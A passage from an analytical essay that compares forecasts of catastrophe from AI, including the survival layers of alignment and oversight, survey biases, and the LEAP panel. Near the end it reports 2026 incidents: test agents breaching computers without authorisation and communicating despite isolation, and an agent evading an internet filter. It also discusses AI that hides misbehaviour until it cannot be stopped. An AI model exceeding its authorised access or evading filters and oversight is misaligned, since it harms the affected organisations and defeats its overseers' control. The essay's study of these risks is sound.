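Bates tried a new structure in a second essay, written for Open Philanthropy's contest. Carlsmith's chain gives no order of events beyond its premises, so Bates added a timeline. He ran thousands of simulations with dates drawn from his survey and recorded whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster came first. The risk of catastrophe from AI that has escaped control fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. When he moved the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly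 halved.

Bates fixed each probability at its mean so that any change in the result would come from the new structure, which is why he started from 9.8% rather than 1.6%. The estimate was almost certain to fall, because he added events that could stop an AI catastrophe but no new ways for one to happen. Part of the drop comes from worlds where something else ruins humanity first, and that part doesn't mean humanity is safer. He also modeled alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk entirely, which he admitted was too simple.

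Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They consider four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that would do so.

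They treat these as four layers of safety, any one of which is enough to prevent catastrophe, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues think this approach puts the burden of proof on optimists, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of just finding flaws in stories of disaster. To bring the risk below 1%, for example, someone equally confident in each layer would have to give it at least a 68% chance of working after all the earlier ones had failed (own arithmetic). But the mathematics is the same as Carlsmith's, so randomly mixing people's answers would skew the results in the same way.

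The 6.25% estimate isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. It covers a few thousand years and includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a future where AI systems hold political power while leaving people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, that even odds of successful oversight are too generous. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half the promising methods of oversight depend on alignment, those methods are useless once alignment has failed. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of working, and the overall risk rises by half, to 9.4%, although Grossi describes the increase as roughly a third. If another set of methods depends on a successful ban, and all three kinds of oversight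 are equally likely, the risk is 10.4%.

This shows how easily someone can choose a neutral-looking 50% without assuming that the earlier layers have failed, even when there are only four steps. It doesn't show that the formula is wrong, because Cappelen and colleagues had said to judge each layer on that assumption, and someone who did so carefully would already have lowered the chance for oversight.

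The layers can also affect each other, which a list of yes-or-no questions doesn't show. Grossi suggests that cuts to nuclear research after accidents such as Chernobyl may have left the world with older and less safe reactors. A failed attempt to ban advanced AI might similarly strengthen one layer but weaken another, by leaving people with outdated methods for controlling AI.

Grossi also worries about survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown layer with even odds of failing halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four reduces it to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for a particular number or even a range. But his example leaves out unknown ways for a layer to fail, which are also impossible to count and would raise the risk.

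### What survives of the skew

Bates was right that multiplying several uncertain numbers tends to produce many low results and a few high ones. This happens even when each person's answers are multiplied only with each other. The 42 respondents' own products have a simple mean more than seven times their geometric mean of odds, and among the superforecasters working alone, the mean total was about ten times the median. An average can therefore poorly describe what a typical respondent believes.

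His stronger claim, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, holds only if the answers are independent, the steps are right and the different answers correspond to real differences between possible worlds. Even then, the simulations below 3%, about 51% of the total, account for at most 1.5 of the 9.6 percentage points of risk. At least 84% of the risk comes from the other simulations (own arithmetic), so a funder who planned only for the most likely kind of world would ignore most of the danger.

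## Is there reason to trust one group's numbers over another's?

Specialists deserve somewhat more trust than superforecasters on Timelines, because recent AI progress surprised the specialists less. On High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, neither group has a record to check. Across all the tournament questions that had closed by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than inaccurate ones.

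### What each group can claim

Superforecasters have been right unusually often on questions whose answers could be checked. But their record covers forecasts only up to about two years ahead, as a commenter pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its tournament. Carlsmith's deadline was 47 years away when Good Judgment's team gave its final answers. The commenter added that Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the research on superforecasters, doubted that longer-range forecasts would be useful.

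Two-year questions may also favour forecasters who expect the present to continue. Most things don't change much in two years, so these forecasters will score well even if they aren't good at spotting exceptions. Expecting continuity may help them less when they forecast a technology that has never existed.

Specialists know how AI systems work and what developers are trying to build next. This should help them most with Timelines and Alignment Difficulty, and less with Disempowerment, which depends on governments and armies as much as on software. Knowing about AI didn't by itself make superforecasters more worried, since the AI experts in Good Judgment's first round had a lower median total than the generalists.

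Some AI systems now also have a good short-range forecasting record. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The comparison relies on forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions.

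Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, has criticised comparisons between AI and human forecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that many of the benchmark's questions concern sports, weather and finance, where AI benefits from access to data, and that people keep an advantage where data are sparse. Data on existential risk are certainly sparse, but that also means there is little evidence that anyone forecasts it well. Few people would adopt a program's estimate of AI risk because it predicts share prices as accurately as a superforecaster, and they should be just as cautious about human forecasters' estimates.

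### Who gets asked

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a major danger. It may have persuaded some experts to worry, or people who were already worried may have joined it. The figures are from the tournament report, as quoted by a reader in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

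Recruitment had an even clearer effect in a survey that Rob Bensinger ran in May 2021. Bensinger, who like Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including MIRI's researchers, former OpenAI employees, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. He received 44 replies (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*).

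He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been for each of two reasons: humanity does too little technical safety research, or AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively. Nobody answered below 1.9%, but 15 of Good Judgment's 21 superforecasters gave totals below 1%.

Bensinger's questions were broader than Carlsmith's. They had no deadline, and a future much better than the present could still count as a bad outcome if it fell far short of its potential. One person who answered 50% to the second question said they would have answered about 15% under a narrower reading. That difference is large, but much too small to explain the gap between 30% and the superforecasters' 0.3%.

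Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. If the 73 people who didn't reply had all answered below 1.9%, the median for everyone he contacted would also have been below 1.9% (own arithmetic). That is very unlikely given where they worked, but still possible with a 38% response rate.

Even people who knew this community well misjudged its views. Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than 10% to a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategic research, 11 did. A reader who commented on the survey results was surprised that they were so high. They were higher than most of about 15 earlier estimates, although most of those estimates came from people at the same organisations.

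A much broader survey, by the research group AI Impacts, produced lower numbers. It questioned people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and their median probability on its extinction questions in 2023 was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods calculates that people who gave up partway through can't have changed this much, because the median would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had left before the end and another 5% had skipped a question. That calculation doesn't cover people who never started. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that funding from effective altruist organisations may have influenced the framing of the survey's questions.

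| Group | What they estimated | Typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bensinger's respondents, 2021 | AI not doing what its deployers wanted makes the future drastically worse | 30% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes before APS systems | 25% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2023 | Human extinction from AI | 5% |
| Good Judgment's team, 2023 | All six premises hold by 2070 | 1% |

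Of the rows in the table, Samotsvety's fits least well with the claim that good forecasters aren't worried. Samotsvety is a forecasting group that invited most of its members because of their strong records on public forecasting sites. A few are also superforecasters, and most had read at least part of Carlsmith's report. Almost all of its forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070 (Samotsvety 2022). The medians from Good Judgment's team imply about 0.5% for roughly the same event.

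Two groups with good short-range forecasting records considered the same report and the same deadline, yet their estimates differed by a factor of about ten. Some of Samotsvety's members had joined through social connections, which made the group lean more towards effective altruism. This might explain its higher numbers. If it does, a person's social circle affects the answer even among people who forecast well.

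### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the superforecasters' answers. He gives three reasons in *Superforecasting the premises*. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him. Without persuasive arguments, he didn't know how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

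He concedes that the third reason has limits. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers should make him less worried. How much less depends on what he expected. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters will be less worried, and would go up to 14% if they weren't. To be consistent, this person has to go down to 9% if the superforecasters are less worried, because 80% of 9% plus 20% of 14% is 10%. If the two results had seemed equally likely beforehand, the person would have to go down to 6% (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

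Carlsmith hadn't written down a forecast of the superforecasters' answers, but he thinks he would have expected them to be lower than his own. That justifies changing his estimate only a little. The justification would be weaker if he had expected their answers to be only slightly lower, since their median was a fifth of his 2021 estimate and he had since moved above 10%.

His first reason is weaker than it looks. He thinks successful forecasters' main advantage may lie in how they weigh considerations. If so, we should expect unpersuasive reviews both from good forecasters who can't fully explain their judgments and from people who are wrong.

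He also conceded that the superforecasters' answers, and the expectations of markets and academic economists, had made him more sceptical of his own reasoning. Investors and economists generally gave explosive, AI-driven growth a lower probability than he did. But these groups may share the same blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent opinions would be.

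### The questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

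Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
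| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they may amount to a single surprise. In that case, they favour the experts' expectations by a factor of about three, rather than the factor of about 65 that four independent tests would give (own calculation).

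The experts' advantage disappeared when technology advanced slowly. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts may therefore have been more optimistic about technology in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. This is a reason not to give too much weight to their better results on AI.

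Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so expecting continuity worked well. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

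FRI also compared people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. A good score on those questions is therefore no reason to prefer a person's estimate of catastrophe, whether high or low.

Two weaker pieces of evidence conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. But a reader of its announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus had done particularly well in a contest run by Scott Alexander, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader stressed that this was a very small sample.

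The next group of tournament questions closes in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would count much more against the superforecasters than against the experts.

### Evidence on the first three premises

Some forecasts of AI progress have been close to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But the forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, by 20 percentage points.

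The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, published by the institute, reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers.

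In spring 2026, the panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The best AI system was at 1.5 hours when the survey began. For the end of the year, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

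In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

If the probability rises steadily between 2039 and 2050, these answers imply that the experts see roughly a 25% chance of AGI by 2043. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters put that chance at 12%. The new panel's superforecasters reach 40% by 2047, a level Good Judgment's team didn't reach until 2070 (own arithmetic). The two teams of superforecasters had different members and used different definitions of AGI. LEAP's AGI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job but doesn't need to do physical work. Still, 12% by 2043 now looks low beside the forecasts of either group on the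 new panel.

Superforecasters have also moved towards experts. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked people to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap roughly halved (own arithmetic).

Some of LEAP's questions need careful reading. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics objected to a question that asked people to predict how the panel would answer instead of forecasting the outcome themselves. The AGI question similarly depends on when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

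Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, expects faster progress than the panel does. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier. The organisation's original model predicted when AI would be so good at coding that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for the work. That milestone is narrower than AGI and could arrive well before it.

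All of this supports a higher probability for Timelines, but the superforecasters were already at 80%. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would increase the product of their medians only from 0.21% to 0.26% (own arithmetic). Faster progress could matter more for the later premises, because if APS systems arrive in 2035, things could go wrong at any point in the 35 years before the deadline.

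The evidence on Incentives is less direct. LEAP's median expert expects the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. Companies clearly want powerful AI, but Carlsmith's premise requires strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand their situation. Developers' investment in agents that work on long tasks is more direct evidence of those incentives than the size of their data centres.

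The 2026 events most relevant to Alignment Difficulty are cases where AI agents broke into computers without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

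These agents gained access that nobody meant them to have, apparently because it helped with a task. Carlsmith predicts this pattern, and it occurred on inputs the systems actually received, which are the inputs that matter for practical alignment. But the OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test, and an agent told to break into practice targets is much closer to attacking a real target than a personal assistant is. The premise is also about how hard safe systems are to build compared with unsafe ones, and a failed safeguard doesn't show that a better one would have been hard to build.

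### Evidence on the last three premises

The 2026 incidents fall far short of High-Impact Failures. They happened in tests, while the premise concerns deployed systems, and they came nowhere near Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in damage. Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web. Even an attack that destroyed the whole company would have cost about 1.3% of the threshold (own arithmetic).

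The incidents don't clearly favour either side, because both expected something like them. Garfinkel had predicted a long period of clumsy attempts that people would notice and correct, and people did notice these. Carlsmith was more worried about systems that behave well until nobody can stop them. The absence of any known case is weak evidence against that worry, since a system that hides successfully wouldn't appear in a list of incidents.

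How people respond to warning shots is more informative. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI announced a wider pause, as the Press Trust of India reported. Someone who trusts warning shots can cite the pauses, but the second failure, so soon after the first, could count against that view. Neither pause shows what companies would do if stopping for years meant losing to a competitor.

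The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June. The median expert and the median superforecaster on LEAP both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Such restrictions fit Aschenbrenner's expectation that governments would step in, but limiting access to a product is much easier than stopping a system that has already escaped control.

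LEAP's panelists also forecast whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both are much higher than the 25% that Good Judgment's team gave High-Impact Failures, but LEAP's conditions are far easier to meet. The damage threshold is a tenth of Carlsmith's, 50 deaths are enough on their own, and the AI doesn't need to seek power. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

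No event has yet tested the Disempowerment or Catastrophe premises, so the forecasts can only be compared with other forecasts. On LEAP, the median expert put the probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. In written comments, panelists again disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first.

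In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 12%, without any assumption about the speed of progress. After four years of unexpectedly fast progress, LEAP's experts gave a slightly lower number, even when they assumed rapid progress. The two panels contain different people, so this doesn't show that anyone became less worried.
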